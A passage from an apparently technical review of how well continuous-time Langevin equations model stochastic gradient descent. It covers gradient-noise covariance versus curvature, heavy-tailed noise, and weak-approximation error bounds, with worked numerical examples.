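If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and labels are drawn from the network's predictions, the expected Hessian of the loss equals the expected outer product of its gradient with itself. Averaged over the inputs, both equal the Fisher information F. If the labels in the training data occur as often as the network predicts, the averaged Hessian is approximately the Hessian H of the training loss. The averaged outer product is approximately the second moment of the single-example gradients, which is their covariance C plus ∇L∇Lᵀ. At a minimum ∇L is zero, so C ≈ F ≈ H and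 the diffusion matrix is approximately ηH/(2B).

For a model of a biased coin, the variance of the gradient noise equals the Hessian exactly at the minimum. The model has no inputs and a single parameter θ, and its probability of heads is p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). If 70% of the recorded tosses are heads, the minimum is at p = 0.7. The gradient for one toss is p − 1 for heads and p for tails, so its variance C is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for every θ. The Hessian is p(1 − p), which is also 0.21 at the minimum but 0.25 at θ = 0.

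In neural networks, the covariance of the gradient noise is usually far from equal to the Hessian of the loss, because the training labels do not occur as often as the network predicts. Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on every training example. It predicts that 1% of the labels will be wrong, but none are. The derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds of the correct label is −0.01, and its square is 0.0001. The second derivative is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The Fisher information is also 0.0099, but nearly all of it comes from the wrong labels, which would have a squared derivative of 0.98. The average squared derivative over the actual labels, called the empirical Fisher, is therefore 99 times smaller than the Fisher information.

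In *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) make the same objection in general terms. With one fixed label per image, the predictions match the labels exactly only if every correct label has probability 1, which would require infinitely large weights. They also argue that no universal constant can relate H and C, because multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies H by 10 but C by 100. This argument is weaker for a log-likelihood, because the probabilities fix its scale.

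### How closely the two matrices agree

Even where C and H differ in size, they can have similar directions. Zhang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and expressed C in terms of the 100 directions of largest curvature. If C and H had exactly the same eigenvectors, the noise components along these directions would be uncorrelated. Their average absolute correlation was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after the researchers rotated C at random. C and H were therefore strongly but not perfectly aligned, and the main exceptions were among the very sharpest directions.

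They then compared the noise variance Cᵢᵢ with the curvature Hᵢᵢ along each of the top 1,000 directions within single fully connected layers. The values followed a power law, Cᵢᵢ ∝ Hᵢᵢ^γ, with γ close to 1 for squared loss and as high as about 1.4 for cross-entropy. If one direction has 100 times the curvature of another, an exponent of 1 gives it 100 times the noise variance, and an exponent of 1.4 gives it about 630 times. The exponent also varies between layers and can change with the learning rate or batch size.

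To explain these exponents, Zhang and colleagues match each example in one minibatch with a similar example of the same class in another. For a given layer, replacing one input with the other changes the output in the same way as a small change in the layer's weights. The resulting change in the gradient is approximately the example's Hessian h times that change in the weights. The covariance of the gradients therefore depends on the average of h², whereas H is the average of h. If the eigenvalues of every h lie between 0 and κ, the average of h² along a direction lies between Hᵢᵢ² and κHᵢᵢ, so they expect γ to lie between 1 and 2. The derivation assumes that the matched examples are close and that the equivalent weight changes have no preferred direction.

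A simple classifier helps explain why the losses differ. Suppose the network gives the wrong label a probability of 0.1 on one example and 0.01 on another, and that the two examples affect different directions equally strongly. The curvatures are 0.09 and 0.0099, a ratio of about 9, while the squared gradients are 0.01 and 0.0001, a ratio of 100. The noise variance therefore grows roughly as the square of the curvature. When many examples affect each direction, much of this difference averages out, which lowers the exponent. With squared loss and a linear model, the curvature does not depend on how well the model fits an example.

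In an experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the largest eigenvalue of each example's Hessian with the average over all examples. The relation between noise and curvature hardly changed for squared loss, but its exponent fell towards 1 for cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, examples with large curvature thus contribute disproportionately to the sharp directions. Zhang and colleagues consider the reason an open problem.

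Evidence also comes from other kinds of model. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It uses a theorem of statistical physics to derive a positive correlation between C and H without assuming a particular architecture, and finds the correlation in several layers. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves that, in its theoretical model, the noise variance in every direction is proportional to the curvature, up to constant factors.

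*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* indirectly tests whether Cᵢᵢ is proportional to the curvature λ in a language model. It starts 50 SGD runs from the same trained NanoGPT, which has 6.6 million parameters, and measures how far the runs spread along its 20 sharpest directions. The Langevin equation predicts a long-run variance of ηCᵢᵢ/(2Bλ) along each direction, so if Cᵢᵢ is proportional to λ, the variance is the same in every direction. The measured variance was nearly independent of λ and proportional to the learning rate. If Cᵢᵢ had instead scaled as λ^1.4, a direction ten times as sharp would have had 2.5 times the variance. This result supports proportionality among the sharpest directions but provides little evidence about the flat ones, which make up most of the parameter space.

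### Noise that depends on the loss

For squared loss, one can read the dependence on position directly from the gradient of a single example. Let fᵢ(θ) be the network's prediction for example i and rᵢ = fᵢ(θ) − yᵢ its error, so that ℓᵢ = rᵢ²/2. Then

∇ℓᵢ = rᵢ∇fᵢ

and the second moment of the gradients is the average of rᵢ²∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ. If the size of the errors is unrelated to the gradients of the predictions, this average is roughly the product of two separate averages. The average of rᵢ² is 2L. Let G denote the average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ. Subtracting the squared mean gradient gives

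C ≈ 2L·G − ∇L∇Lᵀ

The Hessian is G plus the average of rᵢ∇²fᵢ, which is small when the errors are small. Near a minimum with small errors, therefore,

C ≈ 2L·H

This formula accounts for the alignment with the Hessian and the dependence on the loss, and it agrees with the exponent of 1 that Zhang and colleagues measured for squared loss. Halving the loss halves the noise variance if the curvature stays the same. The formula also resolves the problem of units, because the constant of proportionality is twice the loss.

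The example with conflicting targets from the previous section satisfies the formula exactly. With the constant included, its risk is L = θ²/2 + 1/2 and its curvature is 1, so the formula gives C = 2L − θ² = 1 at every θ, as before. The loss at the minimum is 1/2, so the noise persists there. In the example with the shared solution, the noise variance is half the loss everywhere, and both are zero at θ = 0.

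A network with enough parameters can fit every training example exactly. Every rᵢ is then zero, which makes every single-example gradient zero, so there is no gradient noise at any batch size. SGD with a constant learning rate can converge to such a fit. Data augmentation, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network) or conflicting labels usually prevent an exact fit and leave some noise.

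With cross-entropy loss, if the network gives the wrong label a small probability q, the loss is about q and the squared gradient is proportional to q². When the network fits all examples equally well, halving the loss therefore reduces the noise variance to a quarter. When most of the loss comes from a few badly fitted examples, both the loss and the variance are roughly proportional to the number of those examples. The noise never vanishes at finite weights, because q never reaches zero.

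Meng, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise*, measured how gradient noise varies with position around a minimum. They trained a plain convolutional network and a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, by gradient descent with a small learning rate until convergence, then computed the trace of the noise covariance at various distances from the point each network had reached. The trace closely followed a parabola with its lowest value near the minimum. This is expected if the slope and curvature at the minimum differ between minibatches, because variation in slope adds a constant to the noise variance and variation in curvature adds a term that grows with the square of the distance.

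Chaudhari and Soatto inferred the opposite, that one can treat the noise as constant, because the eigenvalue spectra of C looked almost identical after 20%, 40% and 100% of training. However, their plots cover several powers of ten, so a change by a factor of two would be hard to see. Two matrices can also have the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. The spectra therefore do not rule out the changes that Meng and colleagues measured, though they suggest that the overall imbalance between directions persists through most of training.

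In recent measurements on language models, the noise also depends on position. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) trains nanoGPT on web text and finds that the expected size of the noise grows linearly with the size of the gradient. The same is true in the example with a shared solution, where the sizes of the noise and the gradient are both proportional to |θ|.

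*Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) measures the variance of minibatch gradients in OLMo2, a family of language models, after moving the parameters from their initial values by random vectors of chosen lengths. The variance grows with distance from initialisation, and grows more steeply in larger models. This does not contradict the link between noise and loss, because the loss falls along the training path, which random displacements need not resemble. But it does show that a covariance measured at initialisation can be a poor estimate of the noise elsewhere.

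### Power-law tails from Gaussian kicks

Noise that grows with distance can occasionally carry a parameter very far from the minimum, even if each kick is Gaussian. Take a single parameter with risk L = λθ²/2, and suppose that the minibatch gradient has variance C/B = d + Γθ². Here d comes from the variation in slope between minibatches and Γ from the variation in curvature. The diffusion coefficient is

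D(θ) = η(d + Γθ²)/2

and the Langevin equation is dθ = −λθ dt + √(η(d + Γθ²)) dW.

SGD follows the Itô convention, so D belongs inside the derivative in the probability current:

J = −λθp − d(Dp)/dθ

In the long run J must be zero everywhere in one dimension. Write Q for the product Dp. Then dQ/dθ = −(λθ/D)Q, which means that

d(ln Q)/dθ = −2λθ/(η(d + Γθ²))

Integrating gives ln Q = −(λ/(ηΓ)) ln(d + Γθ²) plus a constant. To obtain p one divides Q by D, which adds 1 to the exponent:

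p(θ) ∝ (1 + Γθ²/d)^−(1 + λ/(ηΓ))

For small Γ, the density of θ approaches a Gaussian with variance ηd/(2λ). For any positive Γ, the density at large |θ| falls as a power of |θ|, much more slowly than a Gaussian. The probability that θ is more than x from the minimum falls as x to the power −(1 + 2λ/(ηΓ)).

For example, if λ = 1, η = 0.1, d = 1 and Γ = 10, the density is proportional to (1 + 10θ²)⁻², and the tail probability falls as 1/x³. The variance is 0.1, twice its value at Γ = 0. About 0.3% of the probability lies more than five standard deviations from the minimum, over 5,000 times as much as for a Gaussian. If ηΓ reaches 2λ, the variance becomes infinite, although the density still exists. For SGD itself, *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* calculates that the variance already becomes infinite when ηΓ reaches λ(2 − ηλ), which is 1.9 here instead of 2.

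Meng and colleagues derived a power law of this kind and called the process "power-law dynamic". Their exponent is λ/(ηΓ), without the added 1, because they use a form of the Fokker–Planck equation in which D stands outside the inner derivative. The correct form for SGD is the Itô form. For the numbers above, their exponent would give a tail probability of 1/x instead of 1/x³.

The example relies on an unusually large Γ, since the standard deviation of its minibatch curvature is more than three times the mean. If instead the curvature of single examples has a standard deviation equal to its mean, then Γ = λ²/B and the tail exponent is 1 + 2B/(ηλ). With ηλ = 0.1, the exponent is 21 for a batch of one and 641 for a batch of 32, and the distribution is practically Gaussian. Heavy tails from this mechanism therefore require small batches, a learning rate close to the stability limit, or curvatures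 that differ greatly between examples.

### The dispute over heavy-tailed noise

The power law above concerns the distribution of θ. Whether the gradient noise at a fixed θ has heavy tails is a different question. A long dispute about it began in 2019, when Umut Şimşekli, Levent Sagun and Mert Gürbüzbalaban proposed modeling the noise as α-stable instead of Gaussian.

Şimşekli, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Fractional Underdamped Langevin Dynamics*, explain the mathematics. The central limit theorem applies only to variables with finite variance. If the variance is infinite, a sum of many independent variables can approach an α-stable distribution instead of a Gaussian. The symmetric kind has no simple formula for its density in general, but its characteristic function is

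E[exp(iωX)] = exp(−σ^α|ω|^α)

where σ is a scale and the tail index α lies between 0 and 2. At α = 2 the distribution is Gaussian. Below 2, the probability of a value larger than x falls as x^−α, so smaller values of α mean heavier tails, and the variance is infinite.

The corresponding process in continuous time is Lévy motion, which takes the place of Brownian motion. Its change over a time t has a typical size proportional to t^(1/α), and for α below 2 its path contains sudden jumps. The equation for SGD becomes

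dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + s dZ

where Z is Lévy motion and s is the strength of the noise. To find how s depends on the learning rate, add up the 1/η kicks in one unit of time. Each has a size proportional to η, and a sum of n stable variables grows as n^(1/α), so s is proportional to η^(1 − 1/α). For α = 2 this is the familiar √η. For α = 1.5 it is the cube root of η, and reducing the learning rate 100-fold weakens the noise only by a factor of 4.6 instead of 10. Larger batches would also help less. Quadrupling B would reduce the noise by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.

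For α below 2, the long-run distribution of this equation is not a Gibbs distribution, and Şimşekli and colleagues cite cases in which its peaks are not at the minima of the potential. The jumps would also let SGD leave a valley much sooner, so the dispute matters for theories about flat minima.

The main objection to the 2019 result was about how the noise was measured. According to *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Battash, Wolf and Lindenbaum, 2024), the original study combined the noise of many parameters within one minibatch. Zeke Xie, Issei Sato and Masashi Sugiyama considered this inaccurate and defended the Gaussian model. They compared each parameter's noise separately across many minibatches.

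Pooling noise across parameters can make it look heavy-tailed even when each parameter's noise is Gaussian, because some parameters have much larger noise than others. Suppose the noise is Gaussian for every parameter, with a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of them and 10 for the remaining 1%. In a single histogram of all the values, about 0.5% lie more than five pooled standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.00006% for a Gaussian. An estimator applied to the pooled values would therefore indicate a heavy tail, although no parameter has one. This error is likely in practice because a few directions contain most of the noise in real networks.

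Battash and colleagues adopted the method of Xie and colleagues and found heavy tails nonetheless. For each of several models they selected about 10,000 parameters, fitted both a Gaussian and a symmetric α-stable distribution to the noise of each, and compared the fitting errors:

| Model | Batch size | Gaussian error | α-stable error | Parameters that the α-stable law fits better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
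| EfficientNet-b2 (images) | 32 | 0.0180 | 0.0009 | 99.74% |
| EfficientNet-b2 (images) | 64 | 0.0108 | 0.0010 | 99.58% |
| ViT base (images) | 32 | 0.0649 | 0.0066 | 99.74% |
| ViT base (images) | 64 | 0.0458 | 0.0042 | 99.59% |
| CLIP base (images and text) | 32 | 0.0038 | 0.0028 | 96.60% |
| CLIP base (images and text) | 256 | 0.0040 | 0.0036 | 96.88% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (image generation) | 4 | 0.0073 | 0.0068 | 94.92% |

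The α-stable family includes the Gaussian as a limiting case and has one more adjustable parameter, so it should fit slightly better even if the noise is Gaussian. The percentages in the last column are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, and the errors themselves are more informative. For EfficientNet at batch size 32, the Gaussian error is 20 times as large as the α-stable error, which is strong evidence against Gaussian noise. For CLIP at batch size 256 and for Stable Diffusion, the two errors differ by only about a tenth.

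Battash and colleagues also estimated α for each parameter and found that it varied widely within the same network. In ResNet18, the noise had the heaviest tails in the layers closest to the output. A single tail index for a whole network, as in the original proposal, therefore describes the noise poorly even if the noise of individual parameters is α-stable.

Gradient noise has finite variance even when an infinite-variance distribution fits it better than a Gaussian does. A dataset of N examples has only N single-example gradients at any given θ, and a finite list of finite numbers has finite variance. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics*, prove the same for data from a continuous population, provided that the inputs have finite fourth moments and the network uses common activation functions and losses. By the central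 limit theorem, the noise therefore approaches a Gaussian as the batch size grows.

How large they must be depends on the data. Wu and colleagues use the Berry–Esseen theorem, which bounds the greatest difference between the cumulative distribution of the scaled minibatch noise and that of a Gaussian. Their version of the bound is

A₀√K/√B

where A₀ is a universal constant and K is the kurtosis of the single-example gradient, the average fourth power of its deviation from the mean in units of the standard deviation. A Gaussian has K = 3. If a parameter has K = 300, it needs a batch 100 times as large to obtain the same bound. Wu and colleagues attribute the observed heavy tails to batches that are too small, and report that more parameters have Gaussian noise as the batch size increases.

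The measurements by Battash and colleagues partly support this explanation. Doubling the batch size from 32 to 64 reduced the Gaussian fitting error by between a quarter and two fifths for all six image classifiers they tested at both sizes. But for CLIP, the error did not fall between 32 and 256. The two positions are also more compatible than they appear, because noise with finite variance can look α-stable over the range an experiment covers, as long as the batch is small compared with the kurtosis. The Lévy-driven equation may then describe the moderately large kicks well, but it greatly overestimates the most extreme ones.

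### Rare words and measurements on language models

Huang and Deng describe the question as actively debated and mention two other explanations for the tails. Hodgkinson and Mahoney attribute them to multiplicative noise, in which the random part of a step grows with the parameters, as in the term Γθ². This can explain heavy tails in the parameters, or in noise collected over a training run while its strength changes, but not in measurements that hold θ fixed and vary only the minibatch.

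The other explanation, by Kunstner and colleagues, applies to language models and starts from Zipf's law: a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so a few words are very common and a great many are rare. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) also points to the heavy-tailed frequencies of words and tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

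Rare words can make gradient noise far from Gaussian. If a parameter has a gradient only when a certain word occurs, and the word occurs in one of 1,000 examples, then the gradient is zero in 77% of minibatches of 256 examples. In the rest, it is suddenly large. If every example containing the word gives the same gradient, the kurtosis K of the per-example gradient is about 1,000, roughly the inverse of the word's frequency. The variance is finite, but the minibatch noise becomes approximately Gaussian only when a typical batch contains the word many times. Because word frequencies follow Zipf's law, some words are always too rare for this to happen at the batch size in use.

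*On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* (2026) uses a controlled benchmark whose inputs can be given light or heavy tails, and the heavy-tailed inputs produce heavy-tailed gradient noise. In a linear model with squared loss, the gradient of an example is its error times its input, so an extreme input leads directly to an extreme gradient. In such cases the heavy tails come from the data rather than from SGD.

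*Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) gives the most detailed recent figures. It measures gradient noise in nanochat, a language model with 287 million parameters, at eight points during training. Each time, it divides the same 8,192 token sequences into 32 minibatches of 256 and estimates the tail index α, which is lower for heavier tails, separately for different kinds of weight matrix. In the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, α is close to 2, the value for Gaussian noise. In the second matrix of the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, α is between about 1.18 and 1.27. The noise in the first matrix of these layers has only slightly heavier tails than the noise in the attention layers.

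Rare activity inside the network might explain this contrast. The gradient of a weight in the second feed-forward matrix is proportional to the activity of the hidden unit that feeds into it. If that unit responds to only a few tokens, the gradient is usually close to zero and occasionally large, as it is for a rare word. However, *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* combines all the weights within a matrix before estimating α, so the objection to the 2019 study applies here too. Units with very different levels of activity would produce a low α even if the noise of each weight were Gaussian. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* also reports heavy tails in nanoGPT, using the 2019 method to estimate the index. Separating the two explanations would require following individual weights over many more than 32 minibatches and repeating the measurement at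 several batch sizes.

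## How closely the continuous equation follows SGD

The Langevin equation for SGD comes from matching a single step. Training takes thousands or millions of steps, over which small mismatches may cancel, persist or build up. Mathematicians have proved that the total mismatch is small when the learning rate is small enough, but their bounds apply to averages over many runs and rarely quantify the error at a particular learning rate.

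### Closeness in averages

The randomness in SGD comes from the choice of examples, while the randomness in the Langevin equation comes from a Brownian motion independent of those examples. One run of SGD therefore need not resemble one solution of the equation, but their averages over many runs from the same starting point can be compared. For a quantity g(θ), such as the risk or the squared distance from the minimum, one compares its mean after k steps of SGD with its mean under the equation at time t = kη.

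In their 2018 paper, Li and colleagues use this comparison to define a weak approximation. Fix a time t_max and consider all steps k up to t_max/η. The equation is a weak approximation of order 1 if, for every test function g, there is a constant K independent of η such that

|E[g(θₖ)] − E[g(θ(kη))]| ≤ Kη

The approximation has order 2 if the bound is Kη² instead. The test functions must be smooth and grow no faster than a polynomial. They include all polynomials, so the means, variances and higher moments of the two processes must agree as η → 0.

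Because the definition involves only such averages, an equation with Gaussian noise can approximate an algorithm whose random steps are coin flips. The two distributions may still look very different. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Error Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms via Diffusion Approximation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2019) discusses an example equivalent to the problem with conflicting targets. At η = 1/2, the long-run distribution of θ is uniform between the two targets. For η between 1/2 and 1, all the probability lies on a set of points with total length zero, so θ has no density. The Langevin equation, by contrast, gives a smooth Gaussian at every η.

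Path-by-path closeness is a stronger requirement and makes sense only if one constructs the two sources of randomness together. *Convergence rates and approximation results for SGD and its continuous-time counterpart* (2020) does this by coupling the noise terms to keep the distance between the two processes as small as possible.

### The approximation theorem

Li and colleagues prove that the Langevin equation from the earlier derivation,

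dθ = −∇L dt + √(ηC/B) dW

is a weak approximation of SGD of order 1, and that a slightly different equation has order 2:

dθ = −∇(L + (η/4)|∇L|²) dt + √(ηC/B) dW

The theorem requires independent draws. The derivatives of the risk, up to the third for order 1 and the fourth for order 2, must grow no faster than a polynomial. The gradient of each random loss must also be Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. The constant may differ between draws, as long as all its moments are finite. Order 2 also requires the gradient of |∇L|² to be Lipschitz. An earlier version of the theorem, in *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms* (2015), applied only to finite datasets and needed stronger smoothness conditions.

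Li and colleagues consider the Lipschitz condition on the random gradients their most restrictive assumption. Many neural networks violate it. Networks with several layers multiply weights together, so the curvature can grow without limit as the weights grow. If the downhill direction of every random loss points inwards far from the origin, SGD with a small learning rate stays in a bounded region, and one can change the loss outside that region to meet the condition without affecting any run. This doesn't help with the common ReLU activation function, whose kink makes the gradient jump.

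The proof begins with a single step from a given θ. An SGD step has mean −η∇L, and the average of its product with itself is η²(∇L∇Lᵀ + C/B). If the Langevin equation runs for a time η from the same point, the second quantity is the same up to terms of order η³, but the mean displacement is

−η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L + terms of order η³

The extra term arises because the slope changes as the particle moves, whereas SGD uses the starting slope for the whole step. The one-step averages therefore differ by an amount of order η².

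We can extend the comparison from one step to many by replacing the SGD steps with stretches of the Langevin equation, one at a time. Each replacement changes the final average by order η², provided the rest of the run does not amplify the difference too much. The smoothness conditions limit this amplification over a fixed time. There are t_max/η replacements, so the total error is at most of order η.

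The order-2 equation cancels the extra term by adding −(η/2)H∇L to the drift. Since ∇|∇L|² = 2H∇L, this is the same as adding (η/4)|∇L|² to the potential. The one-step error is then of order η³, and the total error is of order η².

For example, let L = θ²/2 and start at θ = 1. The average position at time t = 1 is as follows:

| Learning rate | Steps | SGD | Order-1 equation | Order-2 equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
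| 0.1 | 10 | 0.3487 | 0.3679 | 0.3499 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.3585 | 0.3679 | 0.3588 |

Halving the learning rate roughly halves the error of the order-1 equation, from 0.0192 to 0.0094, and quarters that of the order-2 equation, from 0.0013 to 0.0003.

The constant K generally depends on the test function, the number of parameters, the Lipschitz constants and t_max. Li and colleagues do not calculate tight values for it. A network may have billions of parameters, so the theorem alone cannot show whether η = 0.1 or even η = 0.0001 is small enough.

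### What the extra term in the potential does

The term (η/4)|∇L|² comes from the finite step size and would be there even without noise. In *A Hessian-Aware Stochastic Differential Equation for Modelling SGD*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out that David Barrett and Benoit Dherin derived the same term for ordinary gradient descent.

In a valley, the slope becomes gentler on the way down. The particle in the Langevin equation slows as it descends, while gradient descent uses the initial slope for the whole step and moves further. Adding (η/4)|∇L|² to L makes the valley steeper, which speeds up the particle to compensate. For L = λθ²/2, the extra term is ηλ²θ²/4, which raises the curvature from λ to λ + ηλ²/2. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 1 becomes 1.05 and a curvature of 10 becomes 15.

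The extra term is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every minimum of L stays where it was. Elsewhere it adds more to the potential in steep regions than in gentle ones. Li and Wang (2022), in *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent*, mention that it can therefore be seen as an implicit regulariser, a preference that comes from the algorithm rather than the loss.

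### Why an order-1 result is weaker than it looks

Gradient flow, which has no noise, is also an approximation of order 1. Ankirchner and Perko show that almost any smooth diffusion matrix can replace C without losing order 1. This is because the noise in these equations has variance proportional to η, so over a fixed time it changes the average of a smooth function by an amount of order η, which is no larger than the permitted error.

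*Error analysis for stochastic gradient optimization schemes using modified equations* (2024) concludes that including the noise does not help explain SGD unless one also modifies the objective to reach order 2. This is too strong, because the order does not determine the size of the error. But an order-1 result does not justify the particular choice D = ηC/(2B), since it would equally justify leaving out the noise. Huang and colleagues ignore finite-step effects in their study of data augmentation and cite the order-1 result as the rigorous justification. The order-2 theorem supports their choice of diffusion matrix better, because reaching order 2 requires matching the covariance of the steps.

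Ankirchner and Perko calculate the part of the error that is proportional to η. For gradient flow, this part is the sum of a contribution from the finite steps and one from the missing noise. The Langevin equation with the correct C removes only the noise contribution. This usually reduces the error, but it can increase it when the two contributions have opposite signs and partly cancel.

This example again uses L = θ²/2, with η = 0.1, a starting point of 1 and a gradient noise variance C/B of 0.3. After ten steps, the average of θ² is 0.1354 for SGD, 0.1353 for gradient flow and 0.1483 for the order-1 Langevin equation. SGD's finite steps make it descend faster than gradient flow, which lowers the average by about 0.014, and the noise raises it by about the same amount. Gradient flow omits both effects and is close to SGD here only because they nearly cancel. The order-2 equation includes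 both and gives 0.1350. After many more steps, the average approaches 0 for gradient flow, 0.0158 for SGD and 0.0150 for the order-1 equation.

For linear regression with noisy labels, Ankirchner and Perko similarly find that the most accurate of the three first-order approximations depends on the batch size. It is the Langevin equation with a noise covariance that varies with θ for small batches, the Langevin equation with constant covariance for medium batches, and gradient flow for large batches. The longer SGD spends fluctuating around the minimum, the larger the batch must be for gradient flow to be the most accurate. They stress that all these results concern the limit of small learning rates and do not estimate the error at a given learning rate.

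### Very long times

The theorem covers a fixed stretch of time, and K may grow rapidly with t_max, so any claim about the long-run distribution of SGD needs a separate argument.

Li and Wang provide one for risks that are strongly convex, meaning the curvature is at least some positive constant in every direction at every point. Individual losses need not be convex, but far from the origin the downhill direction of each must point inwards. Li and Wang first modify the order-2 equation by smoothly switching off its noise outside a large ball. SGD never leaves this ball, so the equation changes only where SGD never goes. Under these conditions and for small enough η, the modified equation stays within Kη² of SGD at every step, however long the run.

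Convexity makes an error from one step fade exponentially, so only about the last 1/η steps contribute to the error at any moment. Each contributes an amount of order η³, so the total is of order η².

Feng and colleagues earlier obtained a similar bound near a minimum around which every individual loss is strongly convex. They expanded the Langevin equation's averages in powers of η and showed that the first two terms of the expansion approximate SGD at all times, but they did not bound the distance between SGD and the equation itself. In a numerical check with 100 million runs for each learning rate, the error of this two-term approximation fell roughly in proportion to η².

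If the risk has several valleys, a small difference near a ridge can send two runs to opposite sides, and errors may grow exponentially with time. Li and Wang can then guarantee the approximation only up to a time proportional to ln(1/η). Reducing η from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles ln(1/η), from 4.6 to 9.2. They point out that such a process takes about that long to leave a saddle point, so their theorem doesn't establish whether the equation predicts these escapes correctly. Crossing a barrier between valleys takes far longer, because the expected time grows exponentially with 1/η.

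Feng and colleagues note that when the loss has several valleys, SGD with bounded noise may stay in one forever, whereas a particle following the Langevin equation can usually reach any point from any other, given enough time. In that case, no bound on the equation's error can hold for all times unless one changes the equation outside the region that SGD visits.

### A quadratic risk with constant noise

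SGD and the order-1 and order-2 Langevin equations can all be solved exactly when L = λθ²/2 and the noise variance C is constant. The steady variance v of SGD satisfies v = (1 − ηλ)²v + η²C/B, as in the example with conflicting targets. The steady variance of each Langevin equation is the diffusion coefficient D = ηC/(2B) divided by the curvature of its potential, which is λ for the order-1 equation and λ + ηλ²/2 for the order-2 equation.

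| Process | Long-run variance | Value for η = 0.5 and λ = B = C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | ηC/(B(2λ − ηλ²)) | 0.333 |
| Order-1 equation | ηC/(2Bλ) | 0.25 |
| Order-2 equation | ηC/(B(2λ + ηλ²)) | 0.2 |

The order-2 equation is the less accurate of the two here. Finite steps make the mean of SGD decay faster and its fluctuations wider. The extra term in the potential corrects the decay of the mean, but it also narrows the fluctuations, which should be wider.

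This does not contradict the theorem. For small η, the variance of SGD exceeds that of the order-1 equation by about η²C/(4B) and that of the order-2 equation by about η²C/(2B). Both differences are proportional to η², as order 2 requires, and at η = 0.05 they are only 0.0006 and 0.0013. The order of an approximation is the rate at which its error shrinks with η, so a second-order method can still have the larger error for a particular quantity. Because the variance is proportional to η, even an order-2 bound guarantees only its leading term.

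The errors depend on the product ηλ. The order-1 equation underestimates the variance of SGD by a fraction ηλ/2, which is 5% at ηλ = 0.1 and 50% at ηλ = 1. In a network with many different curvatures, the same learning rate can be small for the flat directions and large for the sharp ones.

### Matching SGD exactly

For this quadratic, one can do better by choosing both the drift and the noise of the equation to match a whole SGD step. Consider

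dθ = −aθ dt + √(2D) dW

Over a time η, this multiplies the mean of θ by exp(−aη). To match SGD, exp(−aη) must equal 1 − ηλ, so

a = −ln(1 − ηλ)/η

Setting D = av, where v is the long-run variance of SGD, then gives the correct variance after every step. For η = 0.5 and λ = B = C = 1, a is 1.386 and D is 0.462, compared with 1 and 0.25 in the order-1 equation. If the gradient noise is Gaussian, the two processes have the same distribution at the times t = kη.

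The logarithm exists only if ηλ is below 1. At ηλ = 1, the position after one SGD step no longer depends on the position before it, which would require an infinitely strong drift in the continuous equation. When ηλ is between 1 and 2, the mean of SGD still converges to the minimum, but it jumps to the other side at every step.

No diffusion in one dimension can reproduce these jumps, whatever its drift and noise. If two independent particles start at different points and follow the same equation, their paths are continuous, so the lower particle must meet the higher one before overtaking it. Once they meet, their later positions have the same distribution. The average position of the particle that started lower therefore never exceeds that of the other, whereas an SGD step with ηλ above 1 reverses the order of the averages.

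Li, Shen and colleagues extend the logarithmic formula to general risks. Their "Hessian-aware" equation uses the Hessian at the current θ in both the drift and the noise. It is still an order-2 approximation, but its error depends less on curvature. For convex risks whose curvature never exceeds λ, they bound this error at all times by a multiple of η², compared with bounds proportional to ηλ for the order-1 equation and η²λ² for the order-2 equation.

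On a quadratic with several parameters, it can be impossible to match even the covariances exactly. If all the gradient noise lies along one direction, the noise from a single SGD step lies along that direction too. In a continuous equation, noise added early in the step decays for longer than noise added late, and if the curvatures are unequal, this decay changes the direction of the early noise. Li, Shen and colleagues avoid this problem, and the limit at ηλ = 1, by letting the parameters take complex values. The resulting equation no longer describes a particle in an ordinary landscape, but it reproduces SGD exactly on quadratics under certain conditions, for example if the noise covariance and the Hessian have the same eigenvectors.

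They also show how the older equations fail at very large steps. In an experiment with η = 2.1, SGD quickly left a saddle point, but the solution of the order-2 equation stayed near it. Along a direction with curvature −1, the risk falls on both sides of the saddle, but the order-2 equation changes that curvature to −1 + η/2. At η = 2.1 this is +0.05, so the saddle becomes a minimum along that direction.

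Haque, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Accurately Can a Gaussian Approximate Stochastic Approximation Iterates?*, avoid continuous time and approximate the distribution of the iterates directly by a Gaussian, updating its covariance at each step. On the quadratic with constant noise, this update gives the exact variance of SGD, and only the shape of the distribution can be wrong. They divide the distance from the solution by √η to keep its typical size the same as η shrinks. For a constant learning rate, the remaining error in the distribution is then at most proportional to √η, apart from logarithmic factors and an initial effect that decays exponentially. They also prove that this rate cannot be improved in general.

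### The argument that SGD is not Brownian motion

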